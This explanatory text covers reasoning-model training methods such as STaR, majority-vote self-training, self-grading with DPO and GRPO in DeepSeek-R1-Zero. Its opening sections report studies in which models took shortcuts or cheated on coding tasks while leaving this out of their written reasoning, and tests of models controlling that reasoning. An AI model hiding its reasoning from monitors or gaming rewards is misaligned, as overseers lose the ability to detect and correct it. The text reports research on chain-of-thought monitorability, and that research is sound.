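OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought can be monitored in its documentation for the model, as The Stack noted at the model's release. However, OpenAI has seen no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The argument from difficulty may therefore still hold, but only for considerably harder problems than before.

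### Training that changes the steps

Training can also change what a model writes about a method without stopping the model from using it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already reported a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming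 tasks, it largely stopped mentioning them but went on cheating.

A model's written reasoning can fail to match its behaviour even without such a penalty. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints that led to a reward. Young reports that the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Models have also become better at controlling their written reasoning on request. In March 2026, OpenAI found that they were surprisingly bad at this. By December, recent models could more often leave out content when UK AISI told them to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, and 凤凰网 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

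Developers can also strengthen the connection between the written steps and the answer by changing what they reward. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The aim is that someone who has read the reasoning will be less uncertain about what the model will produce. The method made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning had not deteriorated beforehand.

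### Written steps as evidence of autonomy

Whether a model writes out its steps is weak evidence of how autonomous it is. Suppose one model writes a page of physics and reaches the answer that a professor's hint suggested, while another solves a competition problem without writing any working. The first looks more independent, but a person supplied its answer, whereas the second had no help during its attempt.

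Neither model chose its goal or its problem, and reasoning about the answer, whether written or silent, wouldn't change that. A more useful way to find out how much a model contributed to an attempt is to remove the hint or alter the steps and see whether the answer changes.

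## STaR: training on self-written solutions that reach a known answer

Fine-tuning can train a model to reason step by step by default, but someone has to write the worked solutions. In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the model write them instead. The method needs only about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known final answers, which are much easier to collect than full solutions.

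### One round of the algorithm

1. The model sees the worked examples, then writes one solution to each question.
2. A script keeps every solution whose final answer matches the answer key.
3. For each failure, the model sees the correct answer and writes a new solution. The script keeps it if it ends in that answer. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization.
4. The original model is the starting point for fine-tuning on all the solutions kept. The training examples leave out the answers shown in step 3, as if the model had managed without them.
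5. The fine-tuned model goes back to step 1, until accuracy stops rising.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the model solves 300. After seeing the answers to the other 700, it writes solutions that reach them in 150 cases. The first training set then has 450 solutions, and 550 questions contribute nothing. With invented numbers, three rounds might go like this:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
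|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without help | 300 | 420 | 480 |
| Rescued by rationalization | 150 | 130 | 100 |
| Size of training set | 450 | 550 | 580 |
| Questions left out | 550 | 450 | 420 |

Each round builds a new training set instead of adding to the previous one. The set leaves out a question if the model can neither solve it unaided nor write steps that reach the answer after being shown it. Without this second route, called rationalization, the set would include only questions the model solved unaided, and progress would stop once it solved no new ones.

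### What GPT-J learned

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. They tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and on the school maths problems of GSM8K. The table gives the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, prompt examples without steps | 20.9 | 3.0 |
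| GPT-J, prompt examples with steps | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0 | – |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR brought GPT-J almost level with a GPT-3 model about 30 times its size. The comparison with GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone is more informative, because both methods use the same answer key. Fine-tuning on answers alone reached 60.0%, and training on self-written steps added up to 12.5 points. This result also depended on keeping the ten worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning. When they were removed, STaR reached 69.9% with rationalization and only 60.9% without it.

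Rationalization made little difference on GSM8K, which is unsurprising because it supplied solutions for only 0.5% of the training questions. The final training set still lacked more than 70% of the questions.

The third task was to add two numbers of up to five digits, column by column, noting each carry. Even with worked examples, the original GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with rationalization raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% across all lengths, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone. Without rationalization, the model generally had to master one length before it made progress on the next.

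When the researchers later added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never trained on. This is their best evidence that the training did more than elicit an existing ability, although the column method came from the scratchpads of Nye and colleagues. STaR failed with the older and smaller GPT-2, even on arithmetic, because the first round of training needs some correct solutions.

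### Filtering as reinforcement learning

Keeping right answers and discarding wrong ones amounts to giving a reward of 1 or 0. If x is a question, y its known answer, and r̂ and ŷ the steps and answer that the model writes, the expected number of correct answers J changes with the weights as follows:

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | x) ].

The last factor is the change to the weights that would make the written text more likely. The factor 1(ŷ = y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so only solutions with right answers affect the weights. Fine-tuning on the kept solutions roughly follows this formula. STaR simplifies it by generating one solution per question, with the most probable token chosen at each step, and by updating the weights many times before collecting new solutions.

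*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives a related result. Let π₀ be the model that wrote the solutions and π the model in training, each standing for the probability it gives to a solution. The accuracy of π on the training questions is the average of 1(right) · π/π₀ over solutions that π₀ writes. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive number u,

accuracy of π ≥ E[ 1(right) · (1 + log π − log π₀) ].

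Only log π, the log-probability the model assigns to a solution, changes during training. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions increases it, which raises a lower bound on the model's accuracy on those questions. The bound is exact when the model being trained is the same as the one that wrote the solutions, and it usually becomes looser as the two differ more, which is a good reason to collect new solutions every round.

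Full reinforcement learning can directly make a wrong solution less likely, and filtering can't, but the two methods differ less than you might expect from their names. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, comes close to repeated fine-tuning on solutions labelled right or wrong. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that STaR often harms calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, possibly because it trains only on successes.

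### Right answers from wrong steps

A script that checks only the final answer also passes bad reasoning, as in the minibus example. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives the example of Jo, who is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model subtracted in the wrong order and calculated her reading speed as 60 − 90 = −30 pages an hour. It then divided the remaining 120 pages by 30 and correctly answered that she would finish in 4 hours. STaR would keep this solution, including the error.

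Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted 131 flawed solutions that reached the correct answer, all written by a small Qwen model trained on final answers alone. In some, an invalid step happened to give the right number, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In 21, the correct answer appeared suddenly after confused steps. The researchers also had the model answer without writing any steps. For the problems behind those 21 solutions, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the other flawed solutions. They suspect that the model had memorised some of the answers during pretraining.

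Harder questions make the problem worse. Let α be the chance that a solution is sound and ε the chance that an unsound one still passes. The share of unsound solutions among those that pass is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

With ε at 5%, this is just under 5% if the model solves half the questions properly, but 49% if it solves only one in twenty. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a check by three mathematics PhDs of 300 solutions by Qwen3-8B that matched the key. The reviewers rejected 28% of the solutions to problems where one of the first two attempts had matched, and 49% where the first match came only after five to eight attempts. The harder questions, from which a model could learn most, therefore tend to give the worst training data.

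Rationalization adds another source of error, because a model that has seen the answer can give it without a sound argument. One CommonsenseQA question asks where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the labeled answer is the train station. A GPT-J model trained with rationalization wrote that people can wait for flights at the airport, then concluded that the answer was the train station. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) reports that its model often justified an answer by noting that the prompt had provided it. The researchers wrote more detailed instructions and used a judge model to remove such solutions.

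Rao and colleagues instead delete the final answer from each rescued solution and keep the solution only if the model can reach the answer from the remaining steps. This removes arguments like the one about Billy, but a flawed argument that reliably leads to the answer can still pass. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) proposes a more direct check, in which a program recalculates the maths in the steps.

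### Where the gains level off

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind dropped rationalization in ReST-EM, the method described in *Beyond Human Data*. ReST-EM samples 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and keeps up to ten correct ones. In early experiments, the team had found that rationalization produced many more right answers with wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had instead found that, with GPT-J, making sampling more random let more bad reasoning through and gave worse models. The PaLM 2 models used for ReST-EM were much stronger, so a larger share of their right answers probably came from sound steps.

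The largest PaLM 2 model scored 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3%, so repeating the process helped slightly. On APPS, a set of programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made the model worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which suggests that the model was overfitting to the only 2,342 problems in the training set.

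Singh and colleagues also compared training on human-written and model-written solutions to the same set of about 5,000 questions, with one solution per question. The model-written solutions worked better, possibly because they were closer to what the model would write anyway.

Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, applied a similar loop to Google's small Gemma 2 models. They trained on 2,000 new correct solutions in every round, so that later gains could not come from a growing dataset. Unlike STaR, their method continues training the latest model instead of going back to the original. The GSM8K scores, in per cent, were:

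| Rounds of training | 2B model, pass@1 | 2B model, pass@20 | 9B model, pass@1 | 9B model, pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.9 | 76.0 | 66.4 | 88.4 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 89.4 |
| 3 | 56.9 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 90.2 |
| 4 | 57.6 | 83.2 | – | – |

About two thirds of the smaller model's pass@1 gain and over nine tenths of the larger model's came in the first round. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 78.6% to 91.5% in one round.

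Most of this improvement looks like elicitation of ability the model already had. Before any training, the smaller Gemma found a right answer within twenty attempts for 76.0% of the questions (its pass@20), and after four rounds it still got only 57.6% right on the first attempt. The rise in pass@20 to 83% could mean that it learned something more, but some of that rise may come from better formatting, because the marking script required the exact answer format.

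### How much came from the answer key

In all these experiments, the model wrote nearly all the reasoning, and training changed its weights. People chose the goal, collected the questions and supplied the answers or test programs. STaR therefore meets Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement, but it is not a closed loop.

When Costello and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma on 2,000 solutions without filtering them against the answer key, pass@1 rose from 41.9% to 45.1%. With filtering, it rose to 52.5%, so the key accounted for about 7 of the 10.6 points gained in the first round. Without filtering, pass@20 fell from 76.0% to 71.6%.

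The answer key made much less difference in a later experiment. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own solutions to maths problems. Training on correct solutions raised its average score on competition problems by 0.9 points, and training on incorrect ones raised it by 0.5. For a related model and problems with images, the gains were 1.2 points with correct solutions and 1.3 with incorrect ones. Because these gains are so small, the experiment is weak evidence of how much a key helps when a model still has a lot to learn.

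Zelikman and colleagues already suggested replacing the key with a majority vote, which would let STaR train on questions that nobody has answered.

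## Training on answers the model has graded itself

Later in 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues put that suggestion into practice in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They gave the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model the training questions from several benchmarks, without the answers, and had it write 32 solutions to each question. They treated the most common final answer to each question as correct and fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached it.

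In one question, Stefan's family orders a $10 appetizer and four main courses at $20 each, then tips 20%. Two of the three sampled solutions add the tip to a bill of $90 and get $108. The third leaves the appetizer out of both the tip and the total and gets $96. $108 wins the vote, so the first two solutions go into the training set.

The percentages of correct answers, before and after training, were:

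| Benchmark | One solution, before | One solution, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| DROP (reading with numbers) | 70.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 85.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 86.4 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A3 (does one text imply another?) | 60.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 67.9 |

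The written steps mattered, as they had in STaR. When the researchers trained the model on the winning answers without the steps, it solved only 61.6% of GSM8K problems with a single solution per problem.

### What a vote can teach

A vote can be right even when most attempts are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. If its wrong answers are scattered over many values, the right answer still gets the most votes. A vote over 32 solutions can therefore find answers that a single solution often misses, and training on the winning solutions helps the model reach some of those answers in one attempt. After training, a single PaLM solution on GSM8K was almost as accurate as a vote had been before training.

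A vote among the trained model's answers was even more accurate, at 82.1%, so the model had done more than memorise the results of the earlier vote. It may have learned sound methods from questions where that vote was right and applied them to other questions. Accuracy also rose on benchmarks that were not in the training data, for example from 35.8% to 39.0% on AQuA's algebra problems. Without pass@k figures for PaLM, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from eliciting abilities the model already had.

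Wrong pseudo-labels did limited harm because an answer with more votes (28 of 32, say, rather than 9) was more likely to be right and also added more solutions to the training set. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had already suggested using low agreement as a sign that a model is unsure. Agreement doesn't protect against mistakes the model makes consistently, as in the minibus problem.

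People supplied the questions and a few worked examples. When the model made up most of the questions itself, starting from ten real ones, it still reached 66.2% on GSM8K with one solution per question. But voting needs answers that a script can match exactly, which *Semantic Voting* (2025) describes as a strict limit. Two good proofs of a theorem may have almost no sentences in common, so for such tasks the model has to read and judge each attempt.

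### One model as solver and marker

In the closed-loop experiments by Qi and colleagues at Google, a model judged its own solutions to the puzzles about truth-tellers (knights) and liars (knaves). Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "Ann and I are both knights". If Ben were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement would be true and Ben would be a knave. So Ben must be a knave, which makes Ann's statement true and Ann a knight. A puzzle with two people has 4 possible combinations of knights and knaves, and one with eight people has 256. A solution counts as correct only if it identifies everyone correctly.

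One round of self-graded training works as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each puzzle with two or three people.
2. With different instructions, the same model judges each solution 16 times.
3. A script labels a solution good if at least 60% of the verdicts approve it and bad if at least 60% reject it. With 16 verdicts, that means ten or more approvals, or six or fewer. The script discards the rest.
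4. The script pairs good solutions with bad ones for the same puzzle, and training makes the model favour the good ones.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a puzzle x with a preferred solution w and a rejected solution l, training reduces

loss = −log σ( β log[π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)] ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, β sets how strongly preferences count, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the good solution and halving that of the bad one lowers the loss to −log 0.8, or about 0.22. Unlike STaR, DPO also trains the model on the rejected solutions.

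Qi and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on puzzles with two to eight people. They also tried a version with revision, in which the model comments on a solution and rewrites it. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Parameters | Before training | Self-graded | Self-graded with revision | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
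| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The self-graded figures without revision come from the best of four thresholds between 50% and 80%. The other three thresholds left the 1-billion-parameter model worse than before training, and the 12-billion-parameter model gained nothing at the 80% threshold. It would be hard to tell which threshold to use without an answer key, so these figures somewhat overstate how well the closed loop works. A 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family rose only from 17.3% to 19.4% with self-grading, but reached 30.6% with the key.

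### How a poor marker can still help

The 4-billion-parameter Gemma was a poor judge at first. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, it approved 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. Randomly pairing approved with rejected solutions from this sample would rank a right solution above a wrong one in about 30% of pairs and do the reverse in 20%. The other half would contain two right or two wrong solutions. Over thousands of pairs, even this small advantage can push the model in a useful direction.

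For the 1-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives about 26% and 24%, so its verdicts were almost random. It approved only 16 of the 50 right solutions, so it also had few good examples to learn from. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 solutions per model, but they fit the difference in the results.

A second set of experiments suggests that the quality of the marking matters most on harder puzzles. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model first on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five. The table shows what happened when they changed who did the marking at each stage:

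| Marker for the easier puzzles | Marker for the harder puzzles | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model | 44.8 |
| Answer key | The model | 48.0 |
| The model | Answer key | 53.3 |
| Answer key | Answer key | 53.3 |

The fair comparison for the 53.3% is the 44.8% from two self-graded stages, although the study's summary uses the 40.7% from a single self-graded round. The gap is 8.5 points, and the model recovered all of it when only the harder puzzles were graded with the answer key. The order of the puzzles also mattered, since the model reached at most 41.1% when it graded itself on easier and harder puzzles mixed together.

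### Whether the loop brings out hidden ability

Qi and colleagues conclude that self-grading is mostly elicitation. Their best evidence is that the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@32 hardly changed:

| Rounds of self-grading | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0 | 78.0 |
| 1 | 40.7 | 77.4 |
| 2 | 43.3 | 78.2 |
| 3 | 44.1 | 78.8 |

On MATH500, a subset of the MATH problems, three rounds raised pass@1 from 75.8% to 78.3% and left pass@32 at about 94%.

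The 12-billion-parameter result complicates the other part of their conclusion, that self-grading falls well short of an answer key. With revision, the self-graded model scored within a point of the one trained with the key, and on puzzles with six to eight people it scored 27.5% to the other model's 27.0%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Qi and colleagues suggest that models may need known answers less as they get better at criticising and revising their work.

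In the version with revision, the model can revise a solution up to four times in response to its own comments. The script makes a training pair whenever a solution the model judged wrong leads to one it judges right. In a sample of 100 puzzles, one round of revision by the 4-billion-parameter model corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 12 right ones. The smallest model corrected and spoiled similar numbers of answers, especially on harder puzzles.

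Although the 12-billion-parameter model matched the version trained with the answer key in this experiment, a key might have helped it more under other conditions. The version trained with the key did not revise its solutions and had only one round of training. A second stage with the key added several points for the 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers also measured pass@32 only for that smaller model, so the larger one may simply have had more hidden ability to bring out.

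### When self-grading should work

Song and colleagues give three conditions for a round of self-training to help. The model's attempts must vary in quality, its verdicts must favour the better ones, and training must reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. If J is a model's average score, then

J(after training) − J(before) ≥ gap − ε,

where the gap is the generation-verification gap and ε is the loss from imperfect training. If every attempt is the same, filtering cannot change anything, so the gap is zero however good the verdicts are.

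They also define a relative gap, which divides the gain from filtering on each question by the room left for improvement. If a model is right 90% of the time on a question and filtering lifts this to 95%, the gap is 5 points, but the relative gap is 50% because the filter has removed half of the errors. With some ways of asking for verdicts, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used for pre-training. With nearly every method, small models such as a half-billion-parameter Qwen had no positive gap, even though they solved some problems. This fits the failure of the smallest Gemma.

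When Song and colleagues had one model mark another's answers, the gap grew with the marker's ability and shrank with the solver's. As a model gets better at solving, its own answers therefore become harder for it to mark, because the remaining mistakes are more subtle.

A model can't add information about the world just by training on its own output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how it can nevertheless improve. They describe self-training as "sharpening", which means shifting probability towards the answers that the model itself rates most highly. If r(y|x) is the model's own score for answer y to question x, a sharpened model gives

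answer(x) ≈ the y with the highest r(y|x).

The simplest score is the log-probability of the whole answer. It is easy to calculate for an existing answer, but finding the answer with the highest score can be very hard. Suppose a model starts one approach with probability 60% and then chooses among ten equally likely ways to finish, so each complete solution has a probability of 6%. It starts a second approach with probability 40% and finishes it the same way nine times out of ten, so that solution has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token each time, leads to the first approach and a 6% solution. Sampling several complete solutions and comparing their probabilities would usually find the 36% one, and fine-tuning on it would remove the need for the search next time.

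In tests with seven models and six tasks, sampling 50 answers and keeping the most probable often beat greedy decoding. Fine-tuning some of the models on the selected answers also helped. The method depends on coverage, Huang, Block and colleagues' term for the probability that the starting model already assigns to good answers. If a good solution has a probability of one in a thousand, a batch of 50 contains it only about 5% of the time. In their theory, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can overcome this limit.

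Sharpening also assumes that the answers a model rates highly tend to be right. A sharpened version of the model in the minibus example would answer 4 every time.

The assumption may hold for only some kinds of task. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish gaps in factual knowledge from gaps in taste and gaps in computation, where checking can take much less work than solving. They taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. When later training changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one too.

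Davidson and colleagues supplied the correct answer for the model to recognise, so their result may not conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that models barely improve on trivia by filtering their own answers. In self-training, the model has to produce the correct answer at least once before it can approve it.

### Asking a model to correct itself

Several early papers reported that models could find and fix their own mistakes without further training. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, found that some of these results depended on the answer key. The experimenters had used the key to stop the process as soon as the model's answer was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

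Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to solve a problem, review the solution and answer again, with up to two reviews. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | After two reviews | With the key deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
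| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

CommonsenseQA has only five options per question, so being told when to stop is a large advantage. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the options it had not yet tried, two extra attempts would have fixed half of its errors and raised its accuracy to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. Its changes made right answers wrong more often than they made wrong answers right. Rewording the request to review did not solve the problem for the models the researchers tested. They conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

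The same paper also compared a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and the vote scored 88.2%. At least for this model, voting among independent answers worked better than having copies criticise each other.

### Teaching a model to check

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training can greatly improve a model's ability to check its own answers. The researchers trained Qwen models only to judge whether their own solutions to maths problems were right. Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model could not do well by approving everything. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies in the usual way, with rewards for correct solutions.

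Training the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to solve problems barely improved its ability to check solutions. It correctly judged 45.6% of another model's solutions before training and 46.0% afterwards. Training it to check solutions raised this to 62.3% and also made it slightly better at solving problems than ordinary training did, with an average of 21.7% on six sets of maths problems compared with 20.2%. The 7-billion-parameter versions solved problems about equally accurately, at 38.4% and 38.9%, but the one trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens.

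These models had outside help in learning to check solutions. A script compared every solution with a reference answer to determine which of the models' verdicts to reward, so the answer key was now used to grade the verdicts instead of the solutions.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* uses reference solutions more directly. A model often overlooks a mistake in a plausible argument but can find it by comparing the argument with a correct one. In this method, one copy of the model sees the reference solution and comments on an attempt. A second copy sees only the attempt and learns to produce the same comments, with an extra reward for a correct verdict. After training, the second copy can comment on new attempts without reference solutions.

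The researchers tested this with Qwen3-8B on maths problems that it solved in fewer than one in five attempts. After 20 rounds of comments and revisions, it solved 27.4% of them with the trained checker and 20.6% with an untrained one. On science questions that it had never solved in preliminary tests, its score rose from 1.5% to 21.0% with the trained checker, but only to 2.1% with the untrained one. So the poor results of 2023 do not seem to reflect a fixed limit on what models can learn to check.

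One version of the revision training described earlier came closer to a closed loop, because the model responded to its own comments, which it had not been trained to write, without any reference solutions. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% it reached with the trained checker. Both studies removed the need for people or scripts to write the feedback, but still used known answers to judge success.

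### Training without a filter

All these methods select some of a model's outputs over others. Without any selection, a model can deteriorate as it trains on text that it or its predecessors wrote. Shumailov and colleagues described this in "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (*Nature*, 2024).

One cause is that finite samples can miss rare things. If an expression makes up one in a million entries, a random sample of a million entries has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that learned only by counting what was in the sample would then never use the expression, and neither would its successors. Errors in common things can also build up, because each model trains on its predecessor's mistakes.

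A common reply is that this happens only if developers throw the original data away. The simplest case is a chain of generations that each estimate an average from n numbers. Every generation after the first draws new numbers around the previous estimate, with variance σ². If it uses only those numbers, it adds σ²/n to the expected squared error, which therefore grows without limit. If everyone keeps all the earlier numbers as well, the new ones make up only 1/k of the data in generation k, and they add only σ²/(nk²). The total is then

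(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (σ²/n)(π²/6),

so the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation. Dey and Donoho (2024) call this the "π²/6 pathway" to avoiding collapse. Keeping the original data prevents runaway errors in this example, but it does not make the estimate any better than the first one.

Experiments on collapse have mostly used small models, so Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested larger ones in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them. It wrote some texts from scratch and others as continuations of short passages from the original data.

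Over six benchmarks, the smaller model's average fell from 59.9% to between 58.4% and 59.0%, and the larger model's fell from 65.3% to between 63.1% and 63.6%. Both also became slightly worse at predicting the original text. These losses are small for three rounds, and "collapse" seems too strong a word for them. The training settings do not appear to be the cause, because training on a billion tokens from a curated collection of real text raised the smaller model's average to 60.6% and left the larger model's unchanged.

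The researchers also tried a simple filter, sorting the smaller model's texts into three groups by the probability the model assigned them. None of the groups gave any improvement after one round. The method resembles sharpening, but here the model's confidence was apparently little help in identifying which texts were worth learning from.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that self-improvement succeeds elsewhere because people design procedures that "inject external intelligence". That is only partly true of the PaLM experiment, in which people chose the questions, wrote the worked examples and decided to use a vote, but did not tell the model which answers were right. The vote could still help because separate attempts at a maths problem can agree on its one right answer, whereas a web page has no single right continuation.

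## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: long reasoning learned from answer checks alone

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason at length without worked examples. Its researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on problems whose answers a program could check, using reinforcement learning to reward right answers. STaR, by comparison, had started from about ten worked examples. The trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answered. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that it developed its problem-solving strategies "autonomously".

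Developers usually fine-tune a base model on human-written solutions before reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped that stage because they suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

### What the training rewarded

Every problem used the same prompt template, which describes a conversation where an assistant thinks first and then answers, with separate markers around the reasoning and the answer. The template gives no advice on how to reason.

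Each attempt could earn two rewards of equal weight. The accuracy reward went to attempts whose final answer matched the answer key or whose program passed a set of tests. The format reward went to attempts that put the reasoning between the required markers. Guo and colleagues did not use a second neural network to score the attempts because they had found that models learn to exploit such scorers during large-scale training.

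In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million attempts, far more than people could practically have written or marked by hand.

### GRPO step by step

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem with one another:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem.
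2. A script gives each attempt a reward r.
3. The script converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of its group:

 advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model attempts the minibus problem eight times and gets the right answer, 5, twice. Leaving out the format reward, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Using the answer key therefore reinforces the two correct attempts, whereas a majority vote would have reinforced the wrong answer.

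The size of the advantage depends on how hard the model finds the problem:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect, and so does a rare failure. If every attempt in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem. For the same reason, the format reward has no effect once every attempt follows the format. Like STaR, GRPO works only if the model sometimes succeeds, but it also learns from wrong attempts, which STaR throws away.

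Two limits stop the model from changing too much at once. Let ρ be the probability that the model in training gives to an attempt, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the attempt. Training maximises the average over the group of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ) − β·D,

where A is the advantage, and clip() replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2, for example, making a correct attempt more than 20% likelier brings no further benefit in that update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek used a small β of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the whole run.

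PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward, and this network is usually about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. However, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so like STaR, it also reinforces mistakes in attempts that reach the right answer.

### Higher scores and longer answers

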